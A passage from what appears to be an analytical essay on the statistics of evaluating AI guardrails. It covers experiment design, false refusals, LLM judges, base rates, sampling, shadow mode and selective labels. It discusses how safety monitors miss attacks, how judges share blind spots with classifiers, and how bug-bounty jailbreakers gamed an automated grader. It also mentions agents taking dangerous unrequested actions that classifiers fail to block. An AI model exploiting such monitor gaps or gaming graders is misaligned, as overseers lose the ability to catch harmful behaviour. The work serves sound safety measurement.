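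The company should therefore randomise actors, the people or organisations behind the attacks, and accept the full design effect. But it sees only accounts, and one actor can control thousands of them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. Randomising by account would have put about 1,750 of them in each arm. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of the campaign's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

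Some accounts are also used by several actors. In the same report, an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Grouping accounts that share payment details or network infrastructure would help, and Anthropic already tries to attribute suspicious accounts to organisations before it acts. But investigators usually make these connections after an attack has begun, and a randomised experiment has to assign each account when it first appears.

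### False refusals take minutes to measure

Measuring the cost to ordinary users is much easier. Suppose one configuration wrongly refuses 0.38% of conversations and another 0.05%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with average p̄ and difference δ, gives

n per arm = 2 × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 3,100 conversations

Each arm of the invented service receives that many in just under a minute. The experiment needs only about 12 refusals in one arm and two in the other. Even if correlation between conversations from the same user raised the requirement tenfold, the experiment would take less than ten minutes.

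The company can also detect a halving much faster in flags than in breaches. If A flags 0.05% of conversations and B flags half as many, the two arms together produce 3,750 flags a day. The company needs 68 flags to detect the halving, which takes 26 minutes. The same calculation for breaches gave 23 days.

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures come from different measurements. When Anthropic announced the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, it reported that they had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and that the increase "was not statistically significant" in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. This result does not show that the classifiers caused no additional refusals.

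The result supports a much weaker conclusion, because 0.38 points on 5,000 conversations is only 19 additional refusals. Anthropic's 2025 paper put binomial error bars around each system's refusal rate. With error bars of this kind, a 0.38-point rise is not statistically significant once about 1% of conversations end in a refusal. At that rate, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about zero to 0.76 points, so the data are compatible with no rise and with one twice as large as reported. On the invented service, a rise of 0.38 points would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

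Analysing the sample this way also wastes information. Suppose Anthropic ran the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, and the classifiers can only add refusals. Then the classifiers blocked those 19 conversations, and we don't need a significance test to conclude that they have some effect.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared the 0.38%, which they called a refusal rate, with 0.05% for their production system. But their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design explains little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The invented service could distinguish 0.073% from 0.05% in under an hour.

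### Why significant results favour looser guardrails

Suppose a team already uses B and proposes to replace it with A because A causes half as many false refusals. They test both for a week, and the drop in false refusals is highly significant. The expected breaches are 14 under A and 7 under B, but with only 21 in total, the experiment has about 25% power to detect the difference. Three times out of four, the team will report that A significantly reduces false refusals and that they found no significant change in breaches. If they then replace B, there will be two more breaches a day.

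The same rule works against tighter guardrails. A team that proposes replacing A with B will find a significant rise in false refusals and usually no significant benefit. A company that acts only on significant results will keep loosening its guardrails, even if nobody there values convenience over safety, because a guardrail's effect on false refusals reaches significance long before its benefits do.

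Small increases in the breach rate are harder to detect. Ten changes that each raise the rate by a relative 10% would take it from 2% to 5.2%, and a live experiment would need more than four years to detect the first of them. Anthropic's published changes to the Fable guardrails since August have mostly reduced interventions. Gradual weakening would produce this pattern, but so would better classifiers.

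Advertisers have long had a similar difficulty. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online experiments by American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, an advertiser who wanted a 25% return had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, when sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would have a 74% chance of failing to detect any effect from such a profitable campaign. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

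The two economists also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising. They argue that firms with poor information face little pressure to correct their mistakes. Companies with very different guardrails could likewise go years without learning whose guardrails work better.

As Lewis and Rao point out, a small experiment that finds a significant effect tends to exaggerate it. With 21 breaches in the week, the result significantly favours B only if B has five or fewer, which implies a reduction of at least 69%, although the true reduction is 50%. A company that launched configurations based on such results would find that most of them reduced breaches by less than the experiments had estimated.

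### Stopping early, or at a fixed count

An ordinary significance test allows one look at the data, at a time fixed in advance. If the company checks every morning and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive, and the overall rate exceeds 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem. In Lindon and Malek's test, the company calculates two probabilities after each breach: that of the split so far if a fair coin had assigned each breach to an arm, and the average across a range of biased coins. It stops if the second is at least 20 times the first. If the configurations are equally good, this happens in at most 5% of experiments, however often anyone looks. With all biases weighted equally, the company can stop if the first eight breaches are all in A's arm, because the ratio is then 2⁸/9, or about 28.

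Netflix developed such tests to catch faulty software early. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies them to playback errors, among other measures. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) extends them to events whose rate varies over time, such as customer support calls. In a guardrail experiment, if a faulty new configuration let through 40% of attacks, its arm would have 20 breaches a day, and the test would typically stop within a day.

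The saving is small for an ordinary improvement. When B halves the breach rate, each breach adds an average of 0.057 to the logarithm of the ratio, which must reach ln 20, or about 3. Even a test built for this effect therefore needs about 53 breaches on average, or 18 days, and a test that allows for many possible effects needs more. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) describes the trade-off as exchanging power for earlier expected stopping. The tests for counts also assume independent events, so one person who gets through eight times in A's arm could end the experiment. Counting only the first breach of each campaign prevents this but makes the experiment take longer.

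The base rate is also uncertain, so an experiment with a fixed end date may finish with far fewer breaches than planned. Vaccine trials avoid this by running until a set number of participants fall ill. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* reports that the American COVID-19 vaccine trials it covers each needed about 150 cases. They needed more than the 68 in the guardrail example because they had to rule out an effect below 30%, not just show some benefit. Their planners assumed that the vaccine would prevent 50–60% of cases. The binomial calculation for the coin also gives 150 for this threshold, with a true effect of 60% and a power of 90%.

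The length of a trial of this kind depends on how quickly infections occur. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* describes a trial with an interim analysis planned at 75 cases, but infections rose so fast that they passed 150 before the investigators could do it. An interim analysis can also end a trial early. *Safety, Efficacy, and Immunogenicity of a Multivalent Adjuvanted Staphylococcus aureus Vaccine* reports a trial planned for 27 infections, which the investigators stopped after analyzing the results at 13 because success had become too unlikely.

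The invented service could likewise run its experiment until it has 68 breaches. This guarantees the planned power even if attacks are rarer than expected, but the experiment would then take longer. In the vaccine trial, a surge meant many infected people, but 60 breaches on one day of a guardrail experiment may all come from one campaign, so the stopping rule should count campaigns.

### Getting more out of each attack

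Experimenters can get more information from the same attacks by adjusting for what they already know about each user, which reduces the variance. If this explains a share R² of the variation in the outcome, the required sample falls to 1 − R² of its original size. Shops can adjust for past purchases, but many attackers have no history. Anthropic says the poxvirus account was created shortly before use from a randomly generated email address. Even if the company could explain 10% of the variation, the 23 days would shrink only to about 20.

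A proxy, a more common outcome that stands in for breaches, can save far more time. Suppose 40% of attacks under A and 20% under B get a substantive answer, though most of these answers are useless to the attacker. The service then gives 30 such answers a day and can detect the difference in about two days. But the proxy helps only if a configuration that reduces these answers also reduces breaches. A company that used blocked attacks as its proxy would have considered Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe a great success, although most of what it blocked would have failed anyway.

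Proxies for harm can also be inaccurate. In the bug bounty for Anthropic's 2025 paper, participants had to get ten forbidden questions answered, and an automated grader scored how much of the expected content each answer contained. No report succeeded on all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six questions when answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, but none passed on more than five when answers had to match its full detail. Participants with the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. The lower threshold produced more events to count, but many of them were probably not very harmful. A company should therefore check any proxy it uses against the breaches it finds, separately for each configuration.

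The company could also drop the significance test and ask how likely B is to be better. Suppose that after a week A has 14 breaches and B has 7. The difference isn't significant, because two equally good configurations would produce a split at least this uneven 19% of the time. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes what the company believed beforehand. If the prior treats every possible value of B's share of the breaches as equally likely, the probability that B is better is 93%. A sceptic whose prior was equivalent to 20 earlier breaches, split evenly between the arms, would still get 87%. If B has no drawbacks, the company should choose it. If B causes many false refusals, the company has to decide how many it would accept to prevent one breach, a decision it can avoid when it uses a significance test.

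For severe attacks, the result depends mainly on the company's prior, because a whole year yields only about 11 severe breaches, fewer than the 20 imaginary ones in the sceptic's prior. A team that is eager to launch a configuration should therefore not choose the prior. The analysis also has to allow for campaigns, or it will be as overconfident as any other analysis that ignores them.

### Making the looser configuration prove itself

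The drift towards looser guardrails comes from treating "no significant difference" as permission to launch. In a non-inferiority test, the company instead sets a margin, the largest increase in the breach rate it would tolerate, and launches the looser configuration only if the experiment rules out a larger increase.

This can take longer than looking for an improvement. The table assumes that both configurations have a true breach rate of 2%, so the service has two breaches a day. Power is 80%, and the risk of approving a configuration that is worse by exactly the margin is 2.5%.

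| Increase the test must rule out | Breaches needed | Time in the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 65 | 33 days |
| 50% | 191 | 95 days |
| 25% | 630 | 315 days |
| 10% | 3,460 | 4.7 years |

A month is enough only to rule out a doubling of the breach rate, and only if attacks are independent. With campaigns of 50 attacks and ρ = 0.5, even that takes more than two years. Many looser configurations that are just as safe would fail such a test, and ordinary users would keep getting unnecessary refusals. The company may decide that this is unacceptable and launch anyway, based on a proxy or a benchmark. But it will have had to write down a margin first, and on this service a margin of 100% means accepting up to two additional breaches a day.

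## Finding the few real attacks among millions of conversations

The durations above assume that the company knows about every breach, but nobody can read 10 million conversations a day to find them all. Companies rely on a judge, which may be a person but is usually a model, to decide afterwards whether a conversation was an attack or a breach. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake.

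### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate test for something rare can still be wrong almost every time it gives a positive result. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test flags 99 of them, but it also flags 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick. People who guess 99% have ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

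Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the share of conversations that are breaches, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, then

P(breach, given a flag) = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

When b is tiny, a flag means little unless f is about as tiny.

Axelsson applied the rule to software that detects intrusions on computer networks. His hypothetical network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a detector can achieve.

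In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. No experiments in computer security had tested this, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He didn't expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

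### A very accurate judge on the invented service

Breaches on the invented service are about 67 times rarer than intrusion records on Axelsson's network. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it would flag almost all of the three breaches and 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 3,400 would be a breach. If each flag took five minutes to check, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers.

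The company might hope to skip the checking and simply compare the number of flags in each arm, since the false ones should be equally common in both. A's arm would have about 5,002 flags a day and B's about 5,001. But chance alone moves the daily difference by about 100 in either direction. With the usual 80% power and 5% threshold, the time needed to detect a difference of 0.99 flags a day is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10,003 / 0.99² ≈ 80,000 days

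which is about 219 years. The table shows how this depends on the false-positive rate, with sensitivity fixed at 99%.

| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Share of flags that are breaches | Time to detect that B halves breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 219 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3% | 2.3 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 23% | 104 days |
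| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 75% | 32 days |

It can be worth giving up a lot of sensitivity for fewer false alarms. A judge that catches only half the breaches but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would cut the 219 years to about nine.

Even the 219-year estimate holds only if the judge wrongly flags exactly the same share of harmless conversations in both arms. If it flags 0.1000% of them under A and 0.1001% under B, B gets five extra flags a day, which is five times the real difference and in the opposite direction. A gap that small could easily arise, because the two configurations refuse different requests and the judge may wrongly flag refusals and answers at different rates.

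Very low false-positive rates are realistic when a judge only has to recognise copies of known material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of which came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images. This kind of matching can't find a new breach, because there is no fingerprint on file to match it against.

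### Reviewing the flags again

A second judge can re-read only what the first one flagged. It can be slower and more expensive, because it handles about 10,000 conversations a day instead of 10 million. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 10 false flags and 2.9 breaches remain each day. People can read these 13 conversations, and if they classify them correctly, the experiment takes about 24 days, only slightly longer than with perfect knowledge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a retrospective scan of 133 million exchanges in which Anthropic also narrowed automated flags down to a few dozen that staff read.

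The two judges' mistakes are usually related, though. A thriller writer's questions about poison may fool the second judge for the same reason they fooled the first. If the second judge clears only 95% of the false flags, 500 remain each day.

Each stage also discards some real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar system, in which a classifier decides whether the company's coding agent can act without asking the user. The classifier mainly guards against an overeager agent rather than attackers, but the measurement problem is the same. A fast first stage answers yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of dangerous actions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6%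 to 17%.

A 17% loss would do little harm to an experiment if it were the same in both arms. The company would need about 28 days instead of 23 to collect enough breaches, but the ratio between the arms would still be right.

### Reading more of what looks risky

If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they won't find the breaches that the first judge missed. To estimate the total number of breaches, they also have to read some unflagged conversations. A purely random sample is impractical, because reviewers who read 2,000 random conversations a day would find one breach every four and a half years on average.

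Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups by risk and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose a risk score puts 10,000 conversations a day into a high-risk group that contains 90% of the breaches. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 9.99 million. Each conversation then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a breach from the high-risk group counts as 10 and a breach from the rest counts as 9,990. These weights make the estimate right on average:

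0.27 × 10 + 0.00003 × 9,990 ≈ 3 breaches a day

Reviewers now find a breach about every four days, 450 times as often as with random reading.

Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. The score affects only which items the system selects, and a language model then labels them. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation with a less accurate score, the estimates stayed unbiased but their confidence intervals widened by up to 63%.

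Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval almost three times wider than sampling in proportion to the score itself. The less often a design samples low-scoring items, the more weight each violation found among them carries in the estimate.

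The invented service has an extreme version of this problem. Reviewers would find a breach in the low-risk group about once in 91 years, and the estimate would then jump by 9,990. These jumps account for 99% of the estimate's variance, although the low-risk group contains only a tenth of the breaches. If reviewers read 30,000 low-risk conversations in a month and find no breaches, the upper limit from the rule of three is one breach in 10,000 conversations, or about 1,000 a day. So the company can measure the breaches that its score ranks as risky but knows almost nothing about the others.

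It could stop estimating the total number of breaches and instead read all 10,000 high-risk conversations every day. The experiment would then take about 26 days. The comparison works only if the risk score misses the same share of breaches in both arms.

### Subtracting the judge's errors

If the company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct for the errors. The judge flags a share s of the real cases and a share f of the others, so when the true prevalence is θ, the share it flags is

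p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the high-risk group of 10,000 conversations contains 90 of the day's 100 attacks. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags about 131 conversations. The formula gives an attack rate of (0.0131 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005), or about 0.9%, which matches the 90 attacks in the group.

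The same formula is useless for breaches across the whole service. The judge with 99% sensitivity flags 10,003 conversations a day, and the company has to subtract 10,000 false flags to get three, so it would have to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If it estimated the rate from 100,000 harmless conversations, of which the judge flagged 100, the 95% interval would be about 0.08% to 0.12%, or 8,000 to 12,000 false flags a day. The corrected estimate would be three breaches a day, plus or minus about 2,000, and could easily be negative. To reduce the error to one breach a day, people would have to check 384 billion harmless conversations, more than a century of the service's traffic.

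This happens whenever prevalence is far below the false-positive rate, because the numerator is then the difference between two almost equal numbers. Dobi and colleagues note that when prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of detected violations are false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. On the invented service, the false-positive rate is more than 3,000 times the true prevalence of breaches.

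A judge that flags nothing causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of their defects. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported defects in 10% of cases, dividing that 10% by its sensitivity would put the true rate at about 50%. But on one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, so the same calculation gives an estimate of zero whatever the sensitivity. The paper concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate from such a result without independent human data.

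Several recent papers adapt these corrections to language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen formula with a confidence interval and a method for choosing which examples people should label to narrow that interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges and analyses its behaviour in large samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when the judge is weak, because the denominator, s − f, is close to zero. It also considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full data and on that sample. For breaches this rare, a random sample of 10,000 labelled conversations would usually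 contain none, so PPI++ would have almost nothing to start from. The company therefore has to narrow down the traffic before correcting for errors.

### When the judge misses what the guardrail misses

All these methods can cope with a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as it makes them equally often in both arms. If it doesn't, the ratio of breaches that the company measures is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the judge's sensitivities. The company would see the same data in each of these three cases:

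| True breaches per day, A and B | Judge's sensitivity, A and B | Breaches reported, A and B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 90% and 90% | 1.8 and 0.9 | B halves breaches |
| 2 and 2 | 90% and 45% | 1.8 and 0.9 | B makes no difference |
| 2 and 3 | 90% and 30% | 1.8 and 0.9 | B is 50% worse |

Running the experiment for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the company more confident that B halves breaches, whether or not it does. Randomisation doesn't help either, because it makes the attackers in the two arms comparable but doesn't affect how well the judge recognises their successes.

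This error is likely, and it will probably favour the newer configuration. Every breach under B is an attack that B's classifiers missed. If the company built the judge from the same model as those classifiers, or trained it on the same written rules and synthetic examples, the judge will probably misclassify many of the same conversations. A's breaches include some that B would have blocked, and the judge detects those easily. B then looks good partly because the judge is similar to B's own classifiers.

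Published corrections usually assume that this problem doesn't occur. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a company can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made the same point, and measured the model's errors on 164 pairs. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the study applied the same error rates to pairs that did, which it describes as "a plausible but untested assumption". The assumption is less plausible for guardrails, because the configuration determines which attacks become breaches.

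Converting risk scores into estimated numbers of violations has the same weakness. Dobi and colleagues suggest using a labelled sample to learn how likely a violation is at each score, then applying those probabilities to all the traffic in an experiment, which greatly reduces the noise. But if B blocks most attacks with high scores, its remaining breaches will tend to have low scores, and the method will count few of them.

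A company can reduce the overlap by giving the judge information that the guardrail didn't have, such as the complete answer and what the account did over the following week. It can also use a judge model from a different developer. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and checks the labels against human decisions on a sample drawn with the same probabilities as the main one. In an experiment, the company would have to check the labels separately in each arm.

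### Measuring sensitivity from 52 cases

To check a judge's sensitivity, the company needs breaches that it has already confirmed by some other means, and it will rarely have many. In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, or about nine of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The sample was small because the agent first had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody had to notice and label it.

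Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, where it missed 5.7%. The interval for this rate, about 4% to 7%, is much narrower than the one for real cases and lies entirely below it. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it measures misses on synthetic attempts rather than real cases. In the original post, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate on real cases "the honest number".

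The true figure could still be higher. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier may well miss more of those.

For an experiment, the company would want such a sample from each arm. With 52 confirmed breaches per arm and a sensitivity of about 83% in both, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 14 percentage points. An error that size would distort the ratio of the arms' breach rates by less than a fifth, which is acceptable if B halves the breach rate but far too large if B improves it by only 10%. On the invented service, B's arm needs 52 days to produce 52 breaches, and the company would have to find all of them without relying on the judge it wants to test.

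Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the company hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic knew exactly how many dangerous commands there were because it had planted them.

The same post also compares real sessions, but this comparison is much weaker evidence for auto mode's safety than the planted commands. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. For example, 10 harmful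 sessions in each mode would produce the same 6.3% and 2.4% if the systems had flagged 159 sessions with manual approval and 417 with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Grading one classifier with another

The detection rates of 78% and 94% that Zhang and colleagues report for self-assessment measure agreement with a stronger classifier, not with confirmed cases. Suppose that classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and never raises a false alarm. At the 78% rate, self-assessment catches at least 62% of all harmful conversations (78% of 80%). It may also catch any share of the remaining 20%, from none to all, so its true sensitivity could be between 62% and 82%.

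The 1% false-positive rate has the same limitation. A conversation counts as a false positive if self-assessment flags it and the stronger classifier doesn't, even if it contains real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

Self-assessment has found misuse that the other methods missed. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one case involved more than 100,000 child-abuse violations by a single business customer. These discoveries are a strong argument for using self-assessment, but they don't show how much misuse all the methods together still miss.

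With two detection methods, the company could try to estimate how many breaches both miss. If the first method finds 60 breaches and the second finds 50, with 30 in common, the second found half of what the first did. If the methods are independent, the second also found about half of all breaches, so there are about 100 in total. The two methods found 80 between them, which leaves about 20 undetected. But two classifiers from the same company are unlikely to be independent. When they tend to miss the same breaches, their findings overlap more than those of independent methods would, and the estimate is too low.

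Self-assessment is especially likely to share blind spots with other models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained the self-assessing model on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. The model also assesses a conversation it took part in, so a harmful request that an attack made look innocent to Claude may still look innocent afterwards. But the method generalises well. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, it detected them almost as well as before.

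If two arms use different models, the company shouldn't compare their self-assessment flags. 凤凰网 describes a test of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. If two arms using those models had the same number of violations, the one with the largest model would appear to have about six times as many.

A single flag from self-assessment is also weak evidence of an attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the invented service would get 100,000 false flags a day, against at most 100 from real attacks. The method works because Anthropic combines flags. Each night, according to 凤凰网, its system groups them by organisation and passes on the organisations with several high-priority flags in one day. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations would get about 10 flags, while a campaign of 1,000 attacks would get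 about 780 if the method caught 78% of them. Some harmless customers, such as a company that trains security staff, would get far more than 10, but once reviewers have recognised such a customer, they can remember it.

Grouping helps a company find campaigns and ban the people behind them, but it helps much less with an experiment. A campaign still counts as little more than one piece of evidence about A and B, and a person who attacks once and succeeds remains hidden among the false flags.

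### What ban counts measure

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, which rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (2026 edition), more than 16 times as many. Misuse may have increased, but so may the number of users and the company's ability to detect misuse.

The two figures don't count the same thing. The 2025 page covers bans for violating the Usage Policy, which deals with harmful uses. The 2026 page adds violations of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. A ban for signing up from the wrong country therefore counts as much as a ban for writing ransomware, and the nearly 5,000 accounts from the Alibaba campaign count thousands of times more than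 either. The number of bans can also fall for equally unclear reasons. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, so the number fell by more than a third in the following six months.

In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11%, up from about 3% a year earlier. So at least 42,000 bans were wrong in Anthropic's own judgement. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, the total number of wrong bans would be 1.2 million, but it is probably much lower because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

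The company could compare bans between the arms of a randomised experiment, which would at least control for changes in users and rules over time. But if a guardrail's flags lead to investigations, the configuration that flags more will produce more bans, even when both arms have the same attackers and breaches. To avoid this, investigators would have to choose cases without seeing the guardrail's flags. Even then, the number of bans would measure how many attackers they had caught, including many whose attacks had all failed.

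## Recording what the other configuration would have done

Even a perfect judge can't determine whether a blocked attack would have succeeded, because the model never answered the request and the attacker had no answer to build on. The company observes outcomes only for the conversations it lets through. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how this affected fraud detection at Stripe, a payments company. In Manapat's example, Stripe trains a model on nine months of card payments and blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a new model with the same method on newer data, and the new model is much worse. The old model had been blocking the easily recognised fraud, so those payments had no outcomes for the new model to learn from. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but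 that this didn't cause such a large drop. A company that retrains its guardrails only on the traffic they let through could likewise blame attackers for a problem in its own data.

A randomised experiment avoids selective labels by giving each configuration its own attacks, but each attack then tests only one configuration. Each of the invented service's 100 daily attacks would provide more information if its operators could find out how both configurations handle it.

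### Running a configuration in shadow mode

Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate in shadow mode in December 2025. A company can use the same method to score live traffic with a second configuration while the first one acts on it. This adds little computation, because their production system needs only 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of classifiers.

The flag rate is a good estimate of how often the system would interrupt users. It doesn't measure how many of the flagged conversations were attacks, or how many attacks the system missed. On the invented service, a classifier that flags all 100 attacks and 4,900 harmless conversations has the same flag rate as one that flags 5,000 harmless conversations and no attacks. A higher flag rate also doesn't imply better protection. Of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the oldest flagged the most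 production traffic and had the highest number of serious vulnerabilities found per query. The final system had the lowest number, although two others flagged less traffic, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

Shadow mode is more informative when the company compares two configurations on the same conversations. Suppose A and B each flag 5,000 conversations a day, with 4,000 in common. They also agree on the 9,994,000 conversations that neither flags. Any difference between them must come from the remaining 2,000, which a review team could read in a day. The breaches that both configurations miss are the hardest to find, but they would happen under either one, so they don't affect the difference.

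Selective labels still hide part of the difference. Suppose that on a typical day A lets four attacks succeed. B would have stopped three of them but let through one that A blocked, so B's true total is two. With A live, reviewers can see the four breaches and B's flags on three of them, but not that the attack A blocked would have succeeded under B, so B appears to have only one breach. If B is live and A is in shadow, A's breaches are undercounted instead.

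| Live | In shadow | Breaches observed | Shadow configuration flagged | Apparent breaches in shadow | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A company that relies on shadow mode before every launch will tend to overestimate its new configurations, because reviewers see the breaches each one would have prevented but not the ones it would have added.

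Randomisation corrects this. The company can run A live with B in shadow on half the traffic, and B live with A in shadow on the other half. It then counts the breaches that only one configuration would have allowed. These average 1.5 a day for A and 0.5 for B. With p = 1/4 in the formula for the biased coin, the company needs about 29 such breaches, which takes about two weeks instead of 23 days. The experiment gets shorter as the two sets of breaches overlap more. If every breach under B were also a breach under A, about six days would be enough.

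These comparisons require both configurations to use the same model and system prompt. If B uses a newer model or adds instructions to the system prompt, its answers would have been different, so its verdicts on A's answers are weak evidence of how B would have performed.

### Releasing some of what the guardrail blocks

Stripe deals with selective labels by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and waiting to see which turn out to be fraudulent. In Manapat's hypothetical example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50, and Stripe releases 5% of those.

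| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 80%. Each released payment stands for 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the payments that scored above 50 were fraudulent. The model missed another 10,000 frauds, so its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the release, Stripe would know about the 10,000 missed frauds but not what share of all fraud they were.

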